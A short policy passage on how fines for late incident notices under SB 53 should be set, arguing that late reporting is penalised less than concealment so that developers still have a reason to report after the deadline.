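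Penalties for late notice discourage developers from withholding or delaying it, but they can backfire. If a company that misses a three-day deadline faces the same fine on the fourth day as it would for never reporting, it has little legal reason to report after the deadline. A daily fine that starts small would avoid this, provided that the fine for reporting late is always lower than the fine for concealment. SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for both but lets the penalty vary with severity, so a court could impose a smaller fine for a late report.
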